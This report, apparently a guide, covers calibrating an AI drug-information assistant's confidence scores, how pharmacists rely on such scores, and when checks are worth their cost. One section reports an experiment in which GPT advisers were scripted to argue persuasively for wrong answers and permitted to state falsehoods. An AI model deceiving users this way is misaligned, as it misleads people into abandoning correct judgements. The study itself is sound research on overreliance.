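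Lai and Tan then told other participants that the same model was only 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. People followed it slightly less as the figure fell, but even those who read "50%", which is chance level in a task with two possible answers, followed it more than people who saw no figure. This effect disappeared when the researchers added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times". A hospital might therefore do better to write "170 of the last 200 answers were right" than "85% accurate".

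He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's accuracy but did not necessarily improve how they relied on it.

### When the user disagrees with the AI

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students solved visual puzzles with help from an AI. They read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. The students were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that 49.8% is well below 76%, which could suggest that the students gave the record too little weight.

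The study can't establish that, because every student saw the figure. The figure also combined the accuracies of two systems, 87.9% and 62.5%, and matched neither. More importantly, it didn't measure how often the AI was right when its answer differed from the student's, which is when students had to choose between the two. A follow-up analysis covers 206 such trials, and its percentages imply that the AI was right on 108 of them (52%), so students who switched every time would have been right on only about half.

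An AI's accuracy will often be lower in cases where a competent user disagrees with it. Suppose that all 200 drug questions have a yes-or-no answer, that a pharmacist working alone would get 80% of them right, and that the pharmacist's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. They would then disagree in two situations:

- The assistant is right and the pharmacist wrong on 200 × 0.85 × 0.20 = 34 questions.
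- The assistant is wrong and the pharmacist right on 200 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 24 questions.

The assistant is right in 34 of these 58 disagreements, or 59%, even though its overall record is 85%. A pharmacist who defers to it in a disagreement because "it's right 85% of the time" is using the wrong figure. The hospital can estimate the accuracy rate for disagreements if its graders write down their own answers before they see the assistant's.

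### Telling users that the AI is overconfident

A hospital that knows its assistant is overconfident could warn the pharmacists. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of warning in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

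Everyone did ten practice tasks, then 30 real ones without feedback. In the second experiment, participants also read beforehand whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and after each practice task they found out whether their own answer was right. The table compares the groups with the overconfident AI.

| Result with the overconfident AI | No warning or feedback | Warning and feedback during practice |
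|---|---|---|
| People who recognised that it was overconfident | 26% | 74% |
| Rate of following wrong advice | 41% | 32% |
| Rate of rejecting correct advice | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy from using the AI | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Most people understood the warning. They accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones. The small difference in accuracy gain could easily be due to chance. A well-calibrated AI with the same accuracy produced a gain of about 12 points in both experiments.

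The warning also lowered people's trust in the AI's answers, though the answers were as accurate as before. This is understandable, because the warning didn't show which answers were wrong.

Li and colleagues always gave the warning and the feedback together, so it isn't clear which had the effect. Rejecting correct advice was also more harmful in this task than it would be in the pharmacy, because participants had nowhere to look up the answer.

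### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

People might judge an assistant more accurately after seeing it succeed or fail. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each and answered them again.

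The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, right or wrong, and allowed it to make false statements. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record, and the fifth tested whether people still followed its advice.

The third experiment, with 420 students, gives the clearest comparison. Some students learned the correct answer after every question and others never did. For the last question, the researchers chose the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer to this question. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line message stating its answer.

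| How often students switched to the wrong answer | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students whose adviser had been consistently wrong were much less likely to follow it than those whose adviser had always been right. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference, and the ten-point gap in favour of the bad adviser could be due to chance.

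Everyone who followed the adviser on the last question gave up a correct answer, so these percentages are rates of inappropriate reliance. Students who had seen the adviser proved right four times were more likely to accept its first mistake (67%) than students who had received no feedback (38%), which shows a danger of a good track record. Pharmacists whose last 50 lookups all confirmed the assistant's advice may face the same danger.

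Feedback also had less effect when people were unsure of their own answers. In the first experiment, all students received feedback, and they had little confidence in their answer to the last question. After four errors in a row, the adviser still persuaded them 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. In the second experiment, without feedback, advisers persuaded about 90% of students whether their record was perfect, mixed or entirely wrong.

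Some students who received no feedback did notice errors. The early conversations of the third experiment covered questions they felt sure about. Among students who disagreed with the adviser, it persuaded 81% when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But their doubts about particular answers did not make them warier of the adviser on the last question. A pharmacist who corrects the assistant's mistake about a familiar drug might still trust its next answer about an unfamiliar one.

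Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in an AI and lose it only when they see evidence of errors. In their fourth experiment, adults recruited online received feedback. In the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for a human adviser. By the last conversation, the figure was 90% for an AI that had always been right and 55% for one that had been right half the time.

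#### How far these results apply to a real assistant

The advisers were scripted to persuade, which makes them a poor model of unintentional error. An ordinary assistant that gets a drug interaction wrong may hedge or change its answer when the pharmacist objects. The one-line messages are closer to a simple display, and they persuaded far fewer people. Still, a pharmacist can't count on a real assistant's errors being less fluent than its correct answers.

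The questions were also deliberately difficult. In a preliminary test, students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants could not look anything up and earned nothing for being right, and most were undergraduates at one university. Pharmacists know more about drugs, have a reference at hand and have strong reasons to be careful. It is unclear how much their knowledge protects them, because students who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade about it.

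Finally, an adviser that is always right or always wrong is easier to judge than one that is right 85% of the time. We can also learn little about months of use from five short conversations. The experiments are good evidence that people need feedback to notice even an extreme record, but they don't justify applying the percentages to a hospital.

### Learning to read a confidence score

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn how good an adviser is overall, while Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn what an AI's confidence scores mean. On each of 50 trials, 200 people watched coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour an AI judged to have the most dots and how confident it was in that judgement. They decided whether the AI was right and immediately found out if it was.

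The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its scores had a different meaning in each:

| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first ten trials | People's accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

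At first, people accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the end, they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. They had learned how high the score had to be before they should believe it, whereas the people Li and colleagues warned simply became more suspicious.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If the AI states a confidence *c*, the person believes that it is right with probability *v*, where

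$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how much weight they give to differences in its confidence. After each trial, the person compares *v* with the outcome *g* (1 if the AI was right, 0 if wrong) and adjusts both values in proportion to the error:

$$b_{\text{new}}=b+\alpha_b(g-v),\qquad w_{\text{new}}=w+\alpha_w(g-v)\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

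The learning rates *α* determine the size of each step. People in the overconfident group began with *b* at about 0.62, so when the AI stated 50%, they believed it was 65% likely to be right. If it was wrong, the error was −0.65. The group's learning rate for such cases was 0.46, so *b* fell by 0.30, and they then believed an answer stated at 50% was 58% likely to be right. By the last trial, *b* had fallen to −1.9, which lowered that belief to 13%. *w* had also risen from about 0.5 to almost 3, so people were paying more attention to the score as well as discounting it.

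The reversed score was much harder. Of the people who saw it, 44% got 60% or less of the last 20 trials right, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Their final *w* was close to zero, so they had stopped using the score but had not learned to read it backwards. Real scores are seldom reversed like this, but the result shows how strongly people expect higher confidence to mean a better answer, even after dozens of counterexamples.

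People could learn in 50 trials because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Someone who knew the best cut-off could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, which implies an AUROC above 0.99. The pharmacy assistant's AUROC is only 0.65, so its labels contain much less information about which answers are right, and pharmacists could not make up for that with practice.

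Individual pharmacists would find it hard to notice the AI's overconfidence. In 50 answers marked "95% sure", a pharmacist should expect two or three errors if the label is accurate and five if the AI is right only 90% of the time. But even at 90%, about one pharmacist in nine would see two errors or fewer and could reasonably conclude that the label was accurate. Pooling the scored answers from the whole department gives a better estimate than any one pharmacist's experience.

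### When outcomes arrive late or never

Hospital work rarely gives feedback as quickly or clearly as these experiments did. A patient who takes two drugs that interact may feel ill a week later, blame something else, or come to no harm. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Li and Steyvers tested delayed feedback. It would probably help less, because the pharmacist may have forgotten the answer and its label by the time they learn the outcome.

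Missing outcomes can also make an assistant look better than it is. Suppose that only one wrong answer in ten leads to a problem that someone traces back to it. If 30 of 200 answers were wrong, staff would hear about three, and the assistant would seem to be right 98.5% of the time. If ten pharmacists shared the 200 questions equally, each would have about a 74% chance (0.985²⁰) of hearing about no errors in their 20 answers, so most of them could use the assistant for weeks and honestly report that it had never been wrong.

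The hospital can supply some of the missing feedback from its scored cases. In a practice session, pharmacists could read a past question with the assistant's answer and label, decide whether to accept the answer or look it up, and then see whether the assistant was right. The experiments support this idea only indirectly. Li and Steyvers found that people learned quickly with immediate feedback, but Li and colleagues found that ten practice tasks with feedback and a warning changed people's behaviour without making them more accurate.

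The practice cases should include errors as often as they really occur, because a set of mostly memorable mistakes would teach pharmacists to distrust good answers. Fifty randomly chosen cases would show pharmacists that confident errors happen, but would be too few to teach them how often.

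## Correcting the score and choosing what the screen shows

Software can correct a score like "95% sure", so that pharmacists don't have to learn from practice how often answers with that score are right. This correction, called *recalibration*, replaces the raw confidence score with the percentage of past answers at that score that were right. The supplier then has to decide whether to show pharmacists the corrected score, and in what form.

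### Three ways to correct a score

The simplest method is histogram binning. The supplier groups answers with similar scores and replaces each score with the percentage of answers in its group that were right. In the example, "95% sure" becomes 90% and "75% sure" becomes 70%.

Grouping can make calibration worse when some groups contain few cases. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares corrections for the verbal confidence of small models, fitting each correction on half of the answers and testing it on the other half. On one set of academic questions, grouping raised Llama-3.2-3B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.18 to 0.23, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.03.

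*Platt scaling* fits one smooth curve to all the cases. It first converts the raw confidence *c* to log-odds, then stretches and shifts the result:

$$\hat c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\text{logit}(c)+b)}},\qquad \text{logit}(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The software chooses *a* and *b* so that the corrected scores fit the scored answers as well as possible. With only two labels, the curve can pass through both observed shares exactly. For the pharmacy assistant, *a* is about 0.73 and *b* about 0.04, which again turns 95% into 90% and 75% into 70%. If the assistant later says "85% sure", the formula gives 79%. No answers with that label have been scored, so grouping can't correct it, and the formula's 79% is only an estimate.

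Some developers leave out *b*, which gives a method called temperature scaling. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that this method can never move a score from above 50% to below it. Gemma 3 1B stated high confidence on school science questions but got only 26% right. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.69 to 0.26, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.03.

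*Isotonic regression* lets the curve take any shape, as long as a higher raw score never produces a lower corrected one. Suppose the 50 less confident answers had carried two labels, with 17 of 25 right at "80% sure" and 18 of 25 right at "70% sure". The answers with the higher label were right slightly less often, so the method merges the two groups and gives both a corrected score of 35 ÷ 50, or 70%.

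The choice between the three often matters little. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), replacing Platt scaling with either of the others changed ECE by 0.01 to 0.03, but that study had large sets of scored cases. With fewer cases, the evidence is mixed. Ma and colleagues got substantial improvements from 50 scored mathematics answers, often with isotonic regression. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, needed about 20 cases of each type for Platt scaling, 40 for grouping and 80 for isotonic regression to get comparably low errors. Grouping is enough for an assistant that uses two labels. If an assistant's scores spread over the whole scale and the hospital has only a couple of hundred cases, Platt scaling seems safer.

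The hospital also needs to test the correction on answers held out from fitting. Correcting the 200 answers by group and then measuring ECE on the same 200 always gives zero, even if the groups differ only by chance. A better check is to split the answers into five parts, fit the correction on four, measure the error on the fifth, and repeat so that each part is the test set once.

### Why the ranking stays the same

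Shen proves that a correction which keeps all the scores in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged, because any cut-off on the corrected scale selects the same answers as some cut-off on the raw scale. In the example, accepting everything at 90% or above on the corrected scale means accepting the same 150 answers as before.

The assistant's AUROC therefore stays at 0.65. Its Brier score improves slightly, from 0.1225 to 0.1200, because the correction removes only the calibration gap. In Shen's tests, Gemma 3 12B was right on 89% of the science questions and had an ECE of only 0.05 after Platt scaling, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

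Isotonic regression can lose information because it gives every answer in a merged group the same score. In Shen's study, it reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from 20 to five on average, and sometimes to one. Platt scaling keeps the order as long as the coefficient *a* is positive, which a supplier should check. In one of the 15 combinations of model and question set that Ma and colleagues tested, *a* was negative for the true-or-false score, so the correction reversed the ranking.

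Separate corrections for different types of case are an exception, because they can change the order of answers across types. Suppose 100 of the "95% sure" answers concern common pairs of drugs and 95 of those are right, while the other 50 concern rare pairs and 40 of those are right. The total is still 135 right out of 150. The screen could then show 95% for the common pairs and 80% for the rare ones, and AUROC would rise from 0.65 to 0.72. The extra information comes from the type of question, not from the model's confidence.

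Khan and Misri found a strong effect of this kind in Laya, a small model that chooses from a list of options. On questions with 12 options, its confidence averaged 95% and its accuracy was 72%. On questions with three to five options, its confidence was about five points too low. The two errors partly cancelled out, so the overall ECE was 0.07, half the average for the separate question types (0.14). Applying one temperature to every question raised the overall ECE to 0.17, while using a separate temperature for each type halved the average error.

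They also set a cut-off meant to allow a 10% error rate. Laya could answer only 7% of the questions with the original scores and 46% with the corrected scores. Using the original scores with a separate cut-off for each type of question let it answer 45%, so nearly all the benefit came from treating the types separately. The 1,065 questions were artificial and another language model supplied the answer key, so the effects may differ in size in real use.

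### When the cases or the model change

A correction learned on one kind of question can worsen calibration on another. When Ma and colleagues fitted a correction for Llama-3.1-8B on hard mathematics problems and applied it to easy ones, ECE rose by about 0.2, probably because the correction had learned to lower scores and the scores on easy problems were already roughly accurate. Corrections fitted on the easy problems helped on the hard ones. Moving a correction between models was riskier still. One fitted to Qwen3-4B raised Llama's ECE on the easy problems by 0.46 to 0.66.

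Cut-offs have the same weakness. Shen chose cut-offs that kept errors below 20% on science questions, then applied them to questions about common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit by 1 to 31 percentage points.

Testing on a random sample can hide this problem. Khan and Misri's separate corrections helped 31 of 33 versions of Laya when the test questions came at random from the same pool, but only 21 when they held back a whole set of questions. A hospital could run the stricter test by fitting the correction without any answers about antibiotics, for example, and then checking it on those answers. If the correction fails, the hospital should not use it for a newly approved class of drug.

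### What the screen could show

A supplier that has corrected the score can show it to users in several ways, or hide it and use it only to decide when to withhold an answer.

| Display | What the pharmacist might see | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own words | "These drugs are probably safe together" | Wording changes reliance, even when it doesn't match accuracy |
| Raw number | "95% sure" | Often changes reliance, but joint accuracy may not improve |
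| Corrected number | "90% likely to be right" | No clear benefit over a raw number in one small comparison |
| Record behind the number | "135 of 150 answers marked this way were right" | Similar wording looks promising, but this exact form needs a test |
| Accuracy by case type | "8 of 10 answers about newly approved drugs were right" | Mixed results for overall accuracy, none for separate types |
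| Disagreement between runs | "7 of 10 runs advised avoiding this combination" | None from the experiments below |
| Highlighted words | The dose marked in red | Mixed, with a risk of more agreement with the AI |
| No answer | "Please look this up" | Tests of error rates, but not of how users respond |

#### Confidence and joint accuracy

An early experiment shows why a good confidence score may not improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted whether someone in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each person made 40 predictions and could replace any of them with the AI's. Some saw a confidence score, given as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The model was well calibrated, so this score was closer to a corrected one than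 to a chatbot's "95% sure".

People who saw the score switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without the score, people switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence. The score therefore improved trust by making people rely on the AI more when it was more likely to be right. But the joint accuracy of person and AI did not reliably improve.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the same cases were hard for both people and the AI. People were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%, and people were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. When the AI's confidence was low, people's own judgement was no better, and when it was high, they seldom disagreed with the AI. The researchers also told some participants the marital status of the person in each case, which the model lacked. This made little difference, perhaps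 because leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy by only one point.

Pharmacists can check a drug reference when the score is low. This is a good reason to expect the score to be more useful in a pharmacy, but it is not evidence that the score will help. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, found that displaying low confidence reduced trust and agreement and made diagnosis take longer. The extra time is useful only if people spend it finding errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people and AI answering questions together, found that confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer, and that the quality of the AI's explanation mattered a good deal.

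#### Percentages and counts

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared a raw confidence score, a corrected score and a count. Fifty people with no training in skin cancer diagnosis judged 15 photographs of skin lesions, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. The AI was right on 12 of the 15. One group saw no confidence score, one saw the raw percentage (88% on average) and one saw the corrected percentage (80% on average). The fourth saw the corrected score as counts out of 100 similar cases, showing how many the AI would call benign and how many of those would actually be benign.

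Only in the group that saw counts did people switch more often when the AI was more confident. The corrected percentage did no better than the raw one. But none of the displays protected people from wrong advice:

| Display | Switched to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No confidence score | 8 of 18 times |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 times |
| Corrected percentage | 14 of 23 times |
| Count | 12 of 21 times |

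The differences in this table could easily be due to chance. The result for counts is also less solid than it sounds, because each group had only about a dozen people, and a clear pattern in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ. Still, the result fits Lai and Tan's finding that people treated a 50% accuracy figure more sensibly when it also appeared as "5 out of 10".

This is the best argument for showing "135 of 150 answers marked this way were right". The line also shows what the number means and how many cases it rests on, which "90%" does not. A pharmacist can see that "8 of 10" is weaker evidence than "135 of 150", though experiments would have to test whether people take the difference into account. The supplier should remove "95% sure" from the assistant's text so that the screen doesn't show two competing figures.

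Some evidence counts against showing records. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interfaces for high-stakes decisions. Seeing the AI's confidence helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, but people who saw its past performance still tended to follow wrong answers, possibly because past performance described the AI in general, while confidence described the case at hand. The pharmacy record describes past performance but is partly specific to the case, since it covers only answers with the same label.

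Accuracy by case type is less specific to the individual answer. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes conflicting results for overall accuracy figures. A high figure increased trust in one study but had no significant effect on reliance in a loan-prediction task. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a more encouraging example from medicine, "model facts" labels, which give clinical users information about a model's calibration. Accuracy by drug class might fit better in a table on such a label than in a line beside every answer.

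#### Scores for words and steps

An answer can be right about a drug interaction but wrong about the dose, so marking the doubtful part seems sensible. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this on 192 people who did not work in medicine, split into four groups of 48. Everyone saw the same GPT-4o mini answers to eight hard medical questions, four right and four wrong. Participants then answered each question yes or no themselves, and could follow links or search the web before doing so.

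The first group saw no confidence score. The second saw a single score for the answer, and the third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step. The fourth saw the words with the lowest token probabilities on the darkest red background.

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
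| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Highlighting words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, possibly because when a few words are red, the rest of the answer looks as if someone has checked it. Agreement rose for wrong answers as well as right ones, so accuracy did not improve. None of the three displays reliably changed accuracy.

The step-by-step scores left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. With the scores, people clicked on links for 32% of questions rather than 56%, and searched the web for 25% rather than 34%. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain, because the paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers are both well below 32%. Some people seem to have examined the diagram instead of looking for other evidence. This is a serious drawback for a pharmacy, where staff find errors by checking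 the drug reference.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects, because the scoring method and the display changed with it. The word scores were token probabilities, while the model generated the other two as text. The software adjusted only the step scores. The displays were coloured text, a diagram and a bar. The diagram also listed arguments for and against the answer, which could have reassured people whatever the scores were. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the design by arguing that each level of detail needs its own method in practice. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison of three products, but a supplier that highlighted words using a better score might get a different result.

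Other studies of highlighting have had mixed results too. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which marking uncertain text reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. In another, highlighting the code that programmers would probably need to change helped them finish faster. A score that predicts what needs fixing is more useful to a reader than one that shows which words the model gave a low probability.

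#### Labels, percentages and sources

Warren and colleagues' own study, from October 2026, is the largest of these experiments. They showed 5,151 American adults who use AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol. The answer was right or wrong, and most screenshots carried a factuality indicator, meaning a cue to whether the answer is true:

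- a high- or low-confidence label
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the answer's sources
- source icons with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence

The indicators had small effects. On average, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. Plain confidence labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages did. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, which is unsurprising because they no longer needed a clue. The small effects before that point are more informative, and Warren and colleagues say they seemed even weaker for the medical question.

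The experiment doesn't show whether accurate indicators help, because high and low confidence appeared on both right and wrong answers. Following the label could not help anyone pick out the errors. Each person also judged one static screenshot and had no decision to make, which may have made the effects smaller than in real use.

The researchers found a more basic problem when they interviewed eight young AI users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer matched its source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. A pharmacist who reads "95% sure" as "already checked" might therefore not check the reference. Wording such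 as "135 of 150 answers marked this way were right" is harder to misread that way.

#### Rewritten hedges, repeated runs and no answer

A supplier that prefers to show confidence in words rather than numbers can correct the wording. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes software that estimates the confidence expressed in an answer, corrects that estimate with Platt scaling, looks up hedges that fit the corrected score and rewrites the answer to include them. The wording then better matches how often the answers are correct, but readers may still disagree about what "probably" means, and the supplier has to check that the rewriting hasn't changed the advice.

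Showing disagreement between runs, unlike showing a percentage, lets the pharmacist see which recommendations conflict, and so what to look up. But "All 10 runs agreed" may wrongly suggest ten separate opinions. None of these display experiments tested either version.

Withholding an answer depends less on how people interpret a score, because they can't accept an answer they don't see. Shen tested a strict way to decide when a model may answer. The method takes the scored answers above a cut-off and calculates an upper limit on their true error rate, allowing for sample size and the number of cut-offs tried. With 200 scored questions for each task, only three of 22 model-task combinations met a 20% error limit, and none met 10%.

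By the same calculation, the "95% sure" answers could be wrong up to 16% of the time, even though the observed rate is 10%, so they would meet the 20% limit but not the 10% one. Shen tested models, not people, so we don't know whether pharmacists would look up the withheld questions carefully or just ask another chatbot.

### Testing a new display

Because the evidence is mixed, the hospital should test a new display on its own pharmacists before using it. It can use past questions, so that no patient is at risk. For example, it could compare "95% sure" with "135 of 150 answers marked this way were right".

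1. Collect newly scored questions that played no part in the correction. Give each pharmacist 40 of them in the usual proportions: 30 "95% sure" answers, of which three are wrong, and ten "75% sure" answers, of which three are wrong. Vary the questions between pharmacists, so that the result doesn't depend on the same six errors.
2. Assign pharmacists at random to the old display, the new one or no score at all. The group with no score matters because a new display can beat the old one and still be worse than nothing.
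3. Let everyone use the drug reference as they would at work, and record each lookup and the time it takes. Don't reveal the right answers until the end.
4. Count how often pharmacists accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, and keep the two figures apart.
5. Afterwards, ask pharmacists to explain what the score means.

The fourth step is essential because a single acceptance rate can hide a display's effects. The figures below are invented and cover 20 pharmacists and 800 decisions for each display.

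| Display | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 696 of 800 (87%) | 612 of 680 (90%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |
| New display A | 638 of 800 (80%) | 578 of 680 (85%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| New display B | 638 of 800 (80%) | 563 of 680 (83%) | 75 of 120 (63%) |

Both new displays reduce overall acceptance by the same amount. Display A helps pharmacists tell right answers from wrong ones, because acceptance falls by 20 points for wrong answers and only five for right ones. Display B only makes pharmacists more cautious. Acceptance falls by about seven points whether the answer is right or wrong.

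*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses two narrower measures. It counts switches to wrong answers and refusals to switch to right ones, only in cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. This shows more clearly what the AI changed, but the hospital would have to ask pharmacists for their own answer first. They don't normally give one, and doing so might make them more careful, so it would be better to collect first answers in a separate session.

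The test also needs enough people. The 120 decisions about wrong answers come from only 20 pharmacists, and some pharmacists accept more than others whatever the display. If two decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the value Villavicencio and colleagues assumed when planning their study, the number of decisions has to be divided by

$$1+(6-1)\times 0.2=2$$

The 120 decisions then provide about as much information as 60 independent ones, and the 20-point difference between the old display and display A has a margin of error of about 17 points. To detect a ten-point difference, the hospital would need at least three times as many pharmacists for each display. A small hospital could run the test jointly with others that use the same assistant.

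Asking pharmacists which display they prefer, or how confident they feel, can't replace the test. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle study, explanations made students more confident but no more accurate. Before the test, the department should decide how much less often pharmacists must accept wrong answers and how many extra lookups it can handle. After launch, it can score a random sample of accepted answers every few months to see whether the effect lasts once the display is no longer new.

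## Setting rules for high-stakes decisions

Pharmacists have to decide which answers to look up, whatever the screen shows. If each decides alone, one may check everything and another almost nothing. The hospital can set a common rule by comparing the time a check takes with the harm it would prevent.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong one and *k* the cost of a check. Assume for now that a check catches every error. Accepting the answer unchecked then costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and checking it costs *k*, so a check is worthwhile when

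$$(1-p)L>k,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<1-\frac{k}{L}$$

Suppose a pharmacist rates the harm of a missed error at 100 and the burden of a check at 6 on the same scale. The pharmacist should then check any answer that is less than 94% likely to be right (1 − 6/100).

The assistant says it is "95% sure". If that were true, skipping the check would cost 5 on average, which is less than 6, so the pharmacist would skip it. But the corrected figure is 90%. Skipping then costs 10, and the pharmacist should check. An error of five points in the confidence score is enough to reverse the decision. Over the 200 scored answers, the difference adds up:

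| Policy | Checks | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Use the stated numbers (check only "75% sure") | 50 | 15 | 1,800 |
| Use the corrected numbers (check everything) | 200 | 0 | 1,200 |

The arithmetic resembles RiskEval's abstention rule, except that the pharmacist can look up the answer instead of going without one. The decision also stays the same after allowing for sampling error, though barely, since the upper limit of the 95% interval for the "95% sure" answers is just under 94%.

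Few hospitals would want to put a price on a drug error, but the rule depends only on the ratio of *L* to *k*. This ratio is the largest number of checks the department would be willing to make to catch one error, here 100 ÷ 6, or about 17. When 90% of answers are right, catching one error takes ten checks on average, so the checks are worth making.

The assistant's labels affect the decision only if the bar lies between their corrected scores, 70% and 90%. With *k* at 6, that means an *L* between 20 and 60. The pharmacist should check no answers if *L* is below 20 and every answer if it is above 60. An *L* of 60 means the department would make no more than ten checks to catch one error, which seems low for a drug that could injure someone. For serious questions, then, these labels can't reduce the number of checks, but a score that identified a group of answers that were right 98% of the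 time could.

### Checks that miss errors

Pharmacists will sometimes look up an answer and still miss the mistake. If a check catches a share *s* of errors, it is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)sL>k,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<1-\frac{k}{sL}$$

With *s* at 0.8, the bar falls from 94% to 92.5%. With *s* at 0.6, it falls to 90%, and any weaker check on the "95% sure" answers would cost more than it saved. (If checks also lead pharmacists to reject a share *f* of right answers, at a cost of *F* each, the right-hand side of the first inequality becomes *k* + *pfF*.)

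Someone who rereads a case with the AI's answer in view may catch very few of its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which may have encouraged the readers to trust the rest.

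Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Only nine people took part, so this isn't strong evidence that experts are immune to automation bias.

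People can also judge the evidence correctly and still follow bad advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that trainee radiologists who had categorised a breast scan correctly still changed the patient's management to match the AI's wrong estimate in 19.4% of such cases. A pharmacist who confirms that two drugs interact could likewise accept the wrong dose adjustment from the AI.

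A low *s* is a reason to improve the check before giving up on it. The pharmacist should open the drug reference and reach a recommendation before going back to the assistant's explanation. The department can measure *s* by mixing the 30 known errors with other past answers in a practice session. If pharmacists who look up every answer catch 24 of the 30, *s* is 0.8.

### Errors too serious to average

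A single value of *L* treats all wrong answers alike. An unnecessary warning may cost one phone call, while a missed interaction with a blood thinner can kill someone. If *e* is the probability of each kind of error, the cost of skipping a perfect check is the sum over all kinds:

$$\sum_j e_jL_j$$

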